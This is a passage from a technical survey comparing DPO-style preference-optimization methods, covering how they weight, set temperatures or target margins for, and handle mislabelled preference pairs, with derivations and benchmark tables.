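The advantage may not carry over to large models. On HH-RLHF, CW-PO's lead over plain DPO on the same pairs shrank from 9.9 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 14B, although the OPT models showed no such trend. A larger annotator would not help much, since increasing its size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised its agreement with human labels only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

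The annotator is also reliable only on answers like those it trained on. Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5 3B write new answers throughout training and used the annotator to label them. The policy scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, and 85.3% when a separately trained reward model of the same size labelled the answers instead.

### Extra weight for close pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, takes the opposite view of close pairs. In this account, pairs with a large score gap are easy and lead to overfitting, while pairs with a small gap carry the useful information. Margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) first trains a reward model on the human-labelled pairs. It then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a fixed weight based on the reward model's score gap $d$, which is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label:

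$$w(d)=\begin{cases}\sigma(c\,d)/\sigma(d)&\text{if }d>-d_0,\\[2pt]1&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c=c_{\min}+\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{k(|d|-d_0)}}.$$

The factor $c$ is close to $c_{\max}$ for near ties, equals 1 when the gap reaches the threshold $d_0$, and approaches $c_{\min}$ for very large gaps. The constant $k$ sets how sharply $c$ changes.

To see the reason for this form, suppose many people label the same pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share $\sigma(d)$ of them prefer the better answer. Multiplying by the weights turns the two shares into $\sigma(cd)$ and $\sigma(-cd)$, which are the shares for a gap $c$ times as large. The policy's margin therefore settles at $cd$ instead of $d$. For example, at a gap of 0.25, 56% of people would prefer the better answer. With $c=4$, training behaves as if 73% did, and the margin settles at 1.

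For clear pairs, by contrast, the opposite label keeps a weight of 1 once the gap passes the threshold, so the margin settles at $d+\log w(d)$. Since $w(d)$ is at least 0.5 for any positive gap, the margin is at most 0.69 below $d$. The formula lowers a target of 10 only to about 9.6, although Rho describes the target for clear pairs as shrinking towards $c_{\min}$ times its size.

The table compares the weights of MADPO and CW-PO. It uses $c_{\max}=4$ and $d_0=7$, which appear in Rho's experiments, and sets $c_{\min}=0$ and $k=1$ for illustration. A negative gap means the scoring model disagrees with the human label. CW-PO replaces the human label with its annotator's label.

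| Score gap | MADPO | CW-PO |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.00 | 1.00, label reversed |
| −3 | 0.0002 | 0.91, label reversed |
| −1 | 0.07 | 0.46, label reversed |
| 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The extra weight on close pairs is modest and never exceeds 1.42 with $c_{\max}=4$. MADPO's largest effect is on pairs where the reward model scores the dispreferred response slightly higher, which it almost removes from training. But pairs where the reward model scores that response much higher count in full, because Rho sets their weight to 1 to stop the formula from growing without limit. In a stress test, Rho reversed the labels of 30% of the training pairs, chosen from those with large gaps. The gradient stayed close to DPO's with the cap and grew by orders of magnitude without it. The test measured stability but did not assess the quality of the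 resulting summaries.

Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 97,712 pairs of summaries from TL;DR and compared the methods on 1,000 held-out posts. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The table gives the range of net win rates (wins minus losses) across five sampling settings, from always picking the most likely token to ordinary random sampling.

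| Comparison | Net win rate |
|---|---|
| MADPO against DPO | 30.9 to 35.0 |
| MADPO against IPO | 64.8 to 68.0 |
| MADPO against β-DPO | 2.2 to 11.3 |

The lead over DPO is large. However, β-DPO, which varies the temperature during training, comes close to MADPO without using a reward model.

Rho attributes most of the gain to giving close pairs more weight. A version that changed the weights only for gaps below the threshold had a net win rate of 80% to 83% against the untrained model, compared with 42% to 45% for plain DPO and 48% to 52% for a version that changed only the weights above the threshold. But the below-threshold version also kept the near-zero weights on pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response slightly higher. Those weights fall by a factor of thousands, while the weights on close pairs rise by at most 42%, so ignoring doubtful labels may explain more of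 the improvement than Rho suggests. A run that removed only the pairs with doubtful labels would separate the two effects.

The reward model had also trained on the pairs it later scored, so it may have learned some of the wrong labels. Rho acknowledges that the results cover one model family and one task.

### When close pairs deserve more weight

CW-PO and MADPO both use a scoring model to decide which answer is better, but they differ in how strongly they push on a close pair. Suppose two answers have a true gap of 0.25 and training has just begun, so DPO's own gradient weight is 0.50. Averaged over the labels people would give, plain DPO's net push towards the better answer is 0.06, because 56% of the labels favour that answer and 44% favour the other. If CW-PO's annotator estimates the gap correctly, its label always favours the better answer, and CW-PO multiplies DPO's gradient by 0.12.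 The net push is again 0.06, but without the noise of conflicting labels. MADPO's net push is 0.23.

Low weights on close pairs make sense when the label is little better than a coin toss, as it is when a weak annotator supplies it. If the reward model is reliable even on close pairs and the task depends on fine distinctions, it makes sense to give those pairs high weights. Two good summaries, for example, may differ only in one omitted fact. But if the reward model makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, extra weight there trains the policy on those mistakes.

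*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that almost half the pairs in HH-RLHF have a reward gap below 1, and proposes removing them from DPO training. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a model generated four images per prompt and a reward model scored them. DPO on the pair with the largest gap learned faster and ended with better results than DPO on all six possible pairs, and DPO on the pair with the smallest gap gave the worst results. That experiment trained on each set of pairs separately, whereas MADPO trains on pairs with small and large gaps together.

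### Imitating the better answer in close pairs

MixDPO, the method from *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keeps the close pairs but stops comparing their answers. With $A(y_w)$ for the chosen answer's average log-probability per token, the loss on a pair is

$$\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m)&\text{if the score gap is at least }0.5,\\[2pt]-A(y_w)&\text{if it is smaller.}\end{cases}$$

Training moves from pairs with the largest gaps to those with the smallest. In the imitation stage, the rejected answer has no effect, and the update toward the chosen answer no longer depends on the margin.

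One of the closest pairs in UltraFeedback shows how DPO differs from imitation. The prompt asks for a creative word to fill a gap in a sentence. Both answers choose "INFUSE", and they differ only in whether the team needs to infuse ideas "into" or "to" the session. GPT-4 gave both a score of 8. The words before the preposition are identical, so they cancel out in DPO and the model learns mainly about the preposition. Imitation trains the model on the whole sentence, which is a good response.

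The benefit depends heavily on which pairs are treated this way. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 lowered Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.4% to 6.5%, below DPO's. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers in all the pairs, without any preference training, left both Llama and Mistral below 3%.

Small errors in the ranking of pairs also removed the gain. One test swapped the closest 10% of pairs with the next-closest 10%, so imitation applied to the wrong group. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's, although the raw win rate was still much higher than DPO's (30.3% against 16.8%). Measuring closeness by a reward model's score gap gave a length-controlled win rate of 7.1%, and measuring it by the distance between the answers' embeddings (numerical summaries of their content) gave 8.8%. Pairs with similar score gaps should not differ that much,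 so part of the 14.4% may be luck.

MixDPO's results on other models are more encouraging. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reached 29.5% with scores from GPT-4o mini and 29.0% with scores from a reward model, compared with 19.5% for DPO and 24.7% for SimPO. On Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7%, but the Arena-Hard score hardly changed (10.0 and 10.2).

### The policy's own probabilities

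A pair can have a clear and correct label but contain answers that the policy would never write. This often happens with stored (off-policy) data, whose answers come from other models or from earlier versions of the policy. Fresh (on-policy) data, as in online DPO, consists of answers written by the current policy. It shows the policy's actual mistakes but takes more work to produce.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, tried to get some of the benefit of fresh data from a stored dataset. Their argument starts with an imaginary procedure. Pick a prompt, let the current policy write two answers, and keep the pair only if the dataset happens to contain a label for it. After enough attempts, each stored pair appears in proportion to the probability that the policy writes both of its answers. DPO on the resulting data is equivalent to DPO on the stored data with the loss

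$$-\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m),\qquad w(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The gradient step treats both weights as constants. Swapping the labels would leave the product unchanged, so the pair weight contains no information about which answer is better.

The raw probability of a whole answer is unusable as a weight because it is tiny and depends mostly on the answer's length. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Two answers with average token log-probabilities of −0.8 and −1.2 get weights of 0.45 and 0.30, and the pair's weight is their product, 0.14.

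This still leaves a bias against prompts with many good answers, since even the policy's own text gets a low weight when each word is one of many reasonable options. To correct for this, the final version divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point:

$$w(x,y)=\left(\frac{p_1}{q_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{q_2}\cdots\frac{p_n}{q_n}\right)^{1/n},\qquad q_t=\sum_{v}p_t(v)^2.$$

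Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p_t(v)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $p_t$ is its probability for the answer's token at that position. The sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely at some position. Each has a probability of 0.1, so the average is also 0.1 and the ratio is 1. If instead one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the average is 0.82, and choosing the less likely token gives a ratio of 0.12. A token with a probability of 0.1 is therefore typical of the policy in the first case but not in the second. The correction brings the weights of the policy's own answers closer to 1.

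*ConfPO* uses the policy's confidence to select the tokens within each answer that matter most for the preference, and concentrates training on them.

### Tests of WPO

Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO over five random seeds. They used UltraFeedback as the stored data. For the mixed data, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and then scored all six. The table gives average length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with standard deviations in brackets.

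| Model | Data | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Stored | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Stored | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mixed | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) |

The repeated runs make this stronger evidence than most results for pair weights. But changing the data helped much more than changing the weights. DPO on mixed data beat WPO on stored data by more than 10 points for both models, although GPT-4 Turbo's answers and labels probably account for part of the gap. For Llama, WPO's advantage was smaller on the mixed data, as one would expect if WPO makes up for a lack of fresh answers. For Mistral, the advantage stayed about the same.

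The correction for open-ended prompts contributed to the gain, as Mistral's win rate on stored data was 22.0% without it. The weights also raised Mistral's win rate with other losses, from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO and from 14.9% to 21.1% with KTO. With SimPO, the gain was only 0.4 points.

Most of the benefit comes from weighting by the rejected answer. Using only $w(x,y_l)$ worked about as well as using both weights, while using only $w(x,y_w)$ did worse than plain DPO in most settings. One explanation is that lowering the probability of a rejected answer helps when the policy often writes it, but has little benefit when the policy would never write it. A good chosen answer, however, can be useful because the policy would not have found it. For Mistral, whose own answers were poor, training with WPO on stored data gave slightly better results than training on fresh data alone.

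*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction divides the current policy's probability for an answer by that of the model that wrote it. WPO's original weight leaves out this division. Common answers therefore count twice, because they already appear more often in the dataset. If the current policy had written all the data, the correct weight would be 1 for every pair, but WPO's original weight would still favour the most typical answers. It is a proper correction only if the model that wrote the data gave every answer the same probability. The later adjustment reduces this problem but does not remove it. For UltraFeedback, a proper correction would require probabilities from all 17 models that wrote the answers.

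A more recent test in speech synthesis found little benefit. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter speech model, to prefer real recordings to its own output. It then measured word errors by transcribing the model's speech with a speech recogniser.

| Method | Word error rate, $\beta=0.1$ | Word error rate, $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6% | 29.8% |
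| WPO | 4.8% | 25.6% |

Both methods made the model's speech less intelligible than it was before training, when its error rate was 3.9%. WPO did not prevent the collapse at the lower temperature. Both methods also made the real recordings less probable, although these were the chosen answers. The rejected answers in this experiment came from the model itself, so they were already close to fresh data. WPO could therefore change the weights mainly through the chosen answers, which Zhou and colleagues had found to help little.

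## A different temperature, target margin or reference for each pair

CW-PO, MADPO and WPO multiply a pair's loss by a weight. Other methods give each pair its own temperature, target margin or reference model. These settings act inside the logistic function, so their effect on a pair's weight changes as the model learns the pair.

### How the temperature acts as a weight

Let $h$ be the difference between the two answers' log-ratios before scaling by $\beta$, so that the implicit margin is $m=\beta h$. A DPO step then pushes $h$ upwards with a strength of

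$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

If the model misranks the pair, $h$ is negative and both factors grow with $\beta$, so a higher temperature always strengthens the push. If the model ranks the pair correctly, the first factor grows with $\beta$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $e^{\beta h}(\beta h-1)=1$, so the push grows with $\beta$ until the margin $\beta h$ reaches about 1.28, then falls.

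The table shows the strength of the push at three temperatures. Its columns are pairs whose margins are −3, 0 and +3 when $\beta=0.1$.

| $\beta$ | $h=-30$ | $h=0$ | $h=+30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.00004 |

This helps explain why papers describe the same change in $\beta$ in opposite terms. *β-DPO* associates a large $\beta$ with cautious updates, while *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates it with strong ones. A large $\beta$ gives stronger updates at the start of training and on misranked pairs, but the policy moves less by the end. If three of four annotators prefer an answer, training settles at a margin of 1.1 whatever the value of $\beta$. That corresponds to an $h$ of 37 with $\beta=0.03$, but only 3.7 with $\beta=0.3$. *SP²DPO* also states that a small $\beta$ keeps the policy closer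 to the reference model, which is true only if training stops well before it settles.

He et al. prove that no fixed pair weight can reproduce a change in temperature. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect as a pair weight of 3 when $h=0$, but the equivalent weight falls to 1 at $h\approx7$ and to less than 0.01 at $h=30$. A weight recalculated at every step could match the temperature change exactly.

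The factor $\beta$ in front of the gradient matters more when it varies between pairs. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the factor if all pairs share it. If it varies, it changes how much each pair contributes to the update.

### One temperature per batch

β-DPO grew out of an experiment on HH-RLHF in which the best temperature depended on the data. The "low gap" pairs came straight from the dataset. In the "high gap" pairs, an answer from a small fine-tuned model replaced the rejected one. With Pythia 1.4B, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate on low-gap data from 42% to 33%, but tended to raise it on high-gap data.

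β-DPO therefore raises the temperature when a batch has larger margins than usual:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit margin, calculated with the base temperature $\beta_0=0.1$, and $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches. With $\alpha=0.6$, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a temperature of 0.13.

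A filter also fits a normal distribution to recent margins and samples 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with margins near the mean. This mostly removes pairs that are already learned or possibly mislabelled. In a comparison of simpler filters, dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients worked best. *β-DPO* describes these pairs as especially prone to flipped labels.

The changing temperature and the filter each raised the win rate on HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones. For Pythia 2.8B, the win rate was 51.5% with DPO, 55.2% with the changing temperature, 53.4% with the filter and 57.1% with both. For the 410-million-parameter model, the filter helped more than the temperature.

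The size of the temperature's effect is surprising. If margins have a standard deviation of 1, the average margin of 64 randomly chosen pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.125, so with $\alpha=0.6$ the temperature would typically vary by about 8%. All pairs in a batch share one temperature, so the rule cannot weight one pair over another beyond what DPO already does.

The same formula can give each pair its own temperature if the pair's margin $M_i$ replaces the batch average, but the results were worse. The table gives win rates on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

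| Method | 10% high-gap pairs | 40% high-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 29.2 |
| $\beta$ set per pair | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| $\beta$ set per batch | 57.7 | 34.9 |

The paper attributes the problem to outliers. Setting $\beta$ per pair widened the spread of margins, which fits the formula. Early in training, when margins are close to zero, a pair's gradient is roughly proportional to $\beta$. Pairs with margins slightly above the average get a larger $\beta$ and so a larger gradient, which moves their margins further above the average.

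The rule can also produce a negative temperature, as Rho points out. With $\alpha=0.6$ and a running average of 1, a pair with a margin of −3 gets $\beta=-0.14$, and its update then favours the rejected answer. This happens to any pair whose margin is more than $1/\alpha$ below the running average. A batch average rarely falls that far below it, which may be one reason the batch rule is more stable. Rho also objects that a single temperature is a compromise for a batch of mixed pairs and that the filter discards useful pairs. MADPO avoids both problems by weighting each pair separately.

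Setting a temperature for each pair still worked worse than a fixed temperature when the margins came from an outside reward model. In a test with SimPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.7% with a fixed temperature, 49.1% with one per pair and 54.9% with one per batch. The order was the same with a second reward model, but the differences were smaller. The unreliability of the policy's own margins therefore does not fully explain the per-pair rule's poor results.

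### Temperatures from outside judgements

Two later methods set $\beta$ for each pair from outside signals but keep it within fixed positive limits. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, describing objects that are not in the picture. DPO can reduce this, but Qiu and colleagues found that it often weakened the models' general abilities, which they attribute to overfitting on easy pairs.

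DA-DPO estimates difficulty in two ways. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores both answers against the picture. A multimodal language model supplies the log-probability of each answer. For each measure, the method subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen one's and converts the gap to a value between 0 and 1, $\hat c$ for CLIP and $\hat g$ for the language model. It then multiplies $\beta$ by

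$$1+w\,\hat c+(1-w)\,\hat g,$$

where $w$ depends on how often each model's scores agree with the labels. CLIP agrees more often on captions, and the language model on questions about the image. The factor lies between 1 and 2, so with a base temperature of 0.2 the easiest pairs get nearly 0.4.

At the start of training, this can give an easy pair almost twice the weight of a hard one, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as giving easy pairs less weight. Doubling the temperature reduces a pair's weight only once $h$ exceeds 4.4. When answers are long, $h$ reaches that value with little training, so easy pairs may lose their extra weight quickly. A pair that seems easy keeps the extra weight if the policy misranks it.

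To measure the effect, Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on 90% of a dataset of 180,000 pairs and sorted the other 10% into quarters by difficulty. Across three seeds, the gap in implicit reward between the easiest and hardest quarters was smaller with DA-DPO than with DPO, mainly because rewards on easy pairs rose more slowly. This confirms that the method restrains training on easy pairs, but it doesn't show that the model learns more from hard ones. They also report that DA-DPO did better than DPO on tests of hallucination and general ability.

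Answer length can skew the difficulty estimate, because the language model's score is the total log-probability of an answer rather than the average per token. A pair with a short chosen answer and a long rejected one can therefore look easy regardless of their content.

SP²DPO uses language models as judges. For each pair, a judge rates the size of the difference between the answers and its confidence that the difference is real and the label justified. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and the temperature is

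$$\beta_i=0.03+0.27\times\text{size}\times\text{confidence}.$$

A serious factual error rated 0.9 for both size and confidence gets a temperature of 0.25. A difference in style rated 0.2 for size and 0.5 for confidence gets 0.06, so its initial push is about a quarter as strong. Doubt about a label lowers the temperature, which always weakens the push on a pair the model ranks against its label, so SP²DPO has some protection against wrong labels.

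The default version combines three judges with three prompts each, so the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs require about 540,000 judgements before training begins. He and colleagues compared it with DPO at the best of three temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and with random temperatures between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
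|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.8 | 39.0 | 30.7 |
| Random $\beta$ per pair | 6.0 | 39.4 | 32.0 |
| DPO, best single $\beta$ | 7.5 | 41.1 | 34.8 |
| SP²DPO, all judges and prompts | 6.8 | 41.0 | 34.2 |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.6 | 42.2 | 34.2 |

The default version beat random temperatures on all three models but never beat the best single temperature. The judges' ratings therefore seem to contain useful information, although the default and random versions may also have differed in average temperature. The last row is less reliable because He and colleagues picked the best of at least nine versions using the same benchmark. On Mistral 7B, even the best version scored 31.2%, compared with 32.6% for DPO. The main practical benefit is that developers do not have to search for a temperature for each model, but they have to pay for the judgements.

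β-DPO, DA-DPO and SP²DPO all raise the temperature when the gap between answers is larger, despite their different explanations. The per-pair version of β-DPO has no lower limit on the temperature, whereas the other two keep it positive. That difference may matter more than the source of the signal, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

### Target margins that follow the model

A target margin $\tau$ changes a pair's weight to $\sigma(\tau-m)$. SimPO uses the same target for every pair, and DPO with an offset takes each pair's target from outside scores. γ-PO, α-DPO and AMaPO calculate each pair's target from the policy's current probabilities, but they give the larger targets to different pairs.

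Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give larger targets to pairs with larger margins, on the assumption that small margins indicate ambiguous labels. Their method, γ-PO, divides a fixed total among recent pairs so that the average target stays at $\gamma_0$. It chooses the targets $\gamma_i$ that minimise the preference loss plus a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for uneven shares. Solving this problem gives

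$$\log\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_0}=c-\frac{\gamma_0}{\tau}\,\sigma(\gamma_i-m_i),$$

where $c$ is the same for all pairs. Pairs with low margins have a larger last term and therefore smaller targets.

Since $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula also limits the largest target to $e^{\gamma_0/\tau}$ times the smallest. Sun and colleagues list $\gamma_0=0.15$ and $\tau=10$ for Mistral, which allows a difference of at most 1.5%. Even if their $\gamma_0$ still has to be multiplied by the temperature of 2.5, the limit is 4%, and differences this small barely affect the weights.

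In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also give larger targets to pairs that are ahead. Their method, α-DPO, uses SimPO's score $s$ but sets the target to

$$\gamma+\alpha M^*,\qquad M^*=\frac{M-\mu_M}{\sigma_M}.$$

$M$ is the pair's implicit margin against the reference model, and $\mu_M$ and $\sigma_M$ are the mean and standard deviation of these margins over the training data. The target is a constant in the gradient step. If the policy has moved further towards the chosen answer than on most pairs, the target rises and the pair keeps more of its weight.

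Wu and colleagues derive this from the idea that SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every token the same probability. The rule is better understood as a heuristic, because the derivation has a gap. After length normalisation, a uniform model scores every answer equally, so it implies a target of zero instead of SimPO's positive $\gamma$. They also suggest that $\alpha=1$ brings the method into line with DPO, but in their formula before normalisation, the policy's probabilities then cancel out of the loss value, and each pair keeps a constant weight throughout training.

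Deng and colleagues take the opposite approach in AMaPO. They argue that training wastes effort on pairs the policy already ranks correctly and does too little for the rest. With $\mu$ and $\sigma_s$ as the mean and standard deviation of SimPO's scores in the batch, AMaPO first calculates

$$g=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mu-s}{\sigma_s}\,\mu\right)$$

and then sets the target to $\beta e^{g}$ if $g$ is positive and to 0 otherwise.

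Suppose scores in a batch have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a pair two standard deviations below the mean with one two standard deviations above it. The settings are $\gamma=1$ for SimPO and α-DPO, $\gamma_0=1$ and $\tau=10$ for γ-PO, $\alpha=0.2$ for α-DPO and $\beta=3$ for AMaPO. For α-DPO, suppose also that the pairs' implicit margins are equally far from their own average.

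| Method | Target at −1 | Weight at −1 | Target at +3 | Weight at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| γ-PO | 0.96 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| α-DPO | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| AMaPO | 22 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |

γ-PO and α-DPO make small changes in one direction, and AMaPO makes a larger one in the other. AMaPO's target also jumps at the batch mean. A pair scoring 1.01 has a weight of 0.27, and a pair scoring 0.99 has a weight of 0.88, although the policy ranks them almost equally well. If the batch mean is negative, the formula reverses and gives targets to the pairs above the mean. This could happen early in training, when the policy still misranks many pairs.

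Sun and colleagues report that adding their targets to SimPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 54.3% to 55.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 29.3% to 31.2% for Mistral 7B Instruct, from 70.9% to 72.0% for Gemma 2 9B and from 33.3% to 39.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. The first three gains are about the size of the uncertainty in a single run. With Mistral, γ-PO also beat SimPO by 2.0 points when Sun and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, and by 1.4 points when they flipped 20%. The published settings for Mistral allow little variation between targets, so chance or tuning may explain much of its gain.

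For α-DPO, Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% and an Arena-Hard score of 35.7%. Deng and colleagues have since tested the method, and so have Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. That paper proposes a method called RMiPO, which, like AMaPO, gives larger targets to pairs that are behind. RMiPO measures this by how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer, because a stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

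| Method | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 44.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| α-DPO, tested by Deng and colleagues | 21.7 | 46.6 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| α-DPO, tested by Liao and colleagues | 24.6 | 46.6 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| AMaPO | 26.4 | 46.1 | 24.3 | 34.5 |
| RMiPO | 25.2 | 49.1 | 22.3 | 38.1 |

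AMaPO beat SimPO on all four models, but some of its leads were smaller than the inconsistencies in the table. On Mistral Base it led by 2.8 points, while the two tests of α-DPO on that model differ by 3.8. Both groups say they tuned the baselines, yet their DPO and SimPO figures are identical to the last decimal place. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least some of these are probably not new results.

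An ablation of AMaPO's design also gave conflicting results on two models. Removing the target of zero for pairs above the batch mean lowered the length-controlled win rate from 26.3% to 22.3% on Llama 3 8B Base, but raised it from 46.1% to 48.6% on the Instruct model. Removing the exponential also hurt the Base model and helped the Instruct model. This is possibly because the Instruct model's training pairs contained its own answers, ranked by a reward model, so its low-scoring pairs may have been a different mix of hard and mislabelled ones.

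Liao and colleagues argue that developers should adapt the target instead of the temperature $\beta$, because $\beta$ only rescales the gradient, while the target determines which pairs remain active. But $\beta$ also multiplies the log-probabilities inside the logistic function. In SimPO, a pair reaches its target when the difference in average log-probability is $\gamma/\beta$, so changing either constant changes which pairs still have high weights.

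### A trained model as the reference

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, change the weights without changing the DPO formula. They train a model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO, and keep the result as a guide. They then return to the original model and train it again on the same pairs with DPO, using the guide as the reference model. Let $a_{\text{guide}}$ and $a_\theta$ be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the guide and the policy. The weight in the second run is

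$$\sigma\big(\beta a_{\text{guide}}-\beta a_\theta\big).$$

Each pair's weight starts at $\sigma(m_{\text{guide}})$ instead of 0.50, where $m_{\text{guide}}$ is the guide's implicit margin on that pair, measured against the original model. A pair on which the guide reached a margin of +3 starts at 0.95, and one still at −3 starts at 0.05. DPO would give the same pairs the reverse weights at the end of the first run. As the policy's margin on a pair approaches the guide's, the pair's weight moves towards 0.50.

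Like Selective DPO, Pre-DPO therefore favours pairs that the model was able to learn, but it keeps the rest at low weights. Unlike HyPO, it leaves the weight low when the reference model prefers the rejected answer, because this model, the guide, still prefers that answer after being trained on the pair.

Pan and colleagues tested Pre-DPO on the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, tuning the learning rate and temperature for every method. On average, Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 2.6 points over the DPO or SimPO run that produced the guide. Pre-DPO needs no outside judge but requires two training runs.

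Replacing the reference model with the guide also changes the optimal policy. If the guide were optimal for a reward $r$, its probabilities would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r/\beta}$. The optimal policy in the second run would then be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{2r/\beta}$, the same as for standard DPO at half the temperature. Some of the gain could therefore come from letting the policy move further from the original model, although tuning the temperature in standard DPO should already provide part of that benefit.

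The guide has also trained on the pairs it helps to weight. If it has memorised a pair's wrong label, that pair starts the second run with a high weight. Training two guides on separate halves of the data, as Selective DPO does with its scoring models, could avoid this.

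## Allowing for wrong labels

Pair weights, temperatures and target margins change how much a label counts, but few of the methods above explicitly model how labels go wrong. cDPO and rDPO assume every label has the same chance of being wrong. Later methods estimate how much to trust each label, and some train on the reversed label when the original looks wrong.

### How many labels are wrong

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also cites the estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy, and it counts both ambiguous preferences and wrong labels as noise.

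*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared the labels of 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the scores of a separate reward model. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, but it also makes mistakes. If the labels and the reward model were wrong independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 13%. If they share a bias, such as favouring long answers, the comparison misses the errors they have in common.

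Many other pairs have no clear winner. Cho and colleagues count 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge each pair. The annotators agreed unanimously on 42%, disagreed on 46%, and most often chose "tie" on the remaining 12%.

A label that goes against the majority isn't necessarily an error, since under the Bradley–Terry model some honest labels will favour the worse answer. With only one label per pair, a minority opinion and a flipped label look the same.

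### One flip rate for every pair

Suppose every label flips with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, averages the DPO losses for the label and its reverse:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

Label smoothing allows for wrong labels, and its gradient weight is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the weight reaches zero at a margin $m$ of 1.39, where the model gives the label an 80% chance of being right. Beyond that point, training pulls the margin back down.

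Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the cDPO loss is biased. Averaged over random flips, it does not equal the DPO loss on the true labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it, then rescales the result:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The gradient weight is $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the two corrections change DPO's weights in opposite directions:

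| Method | Weight at −3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
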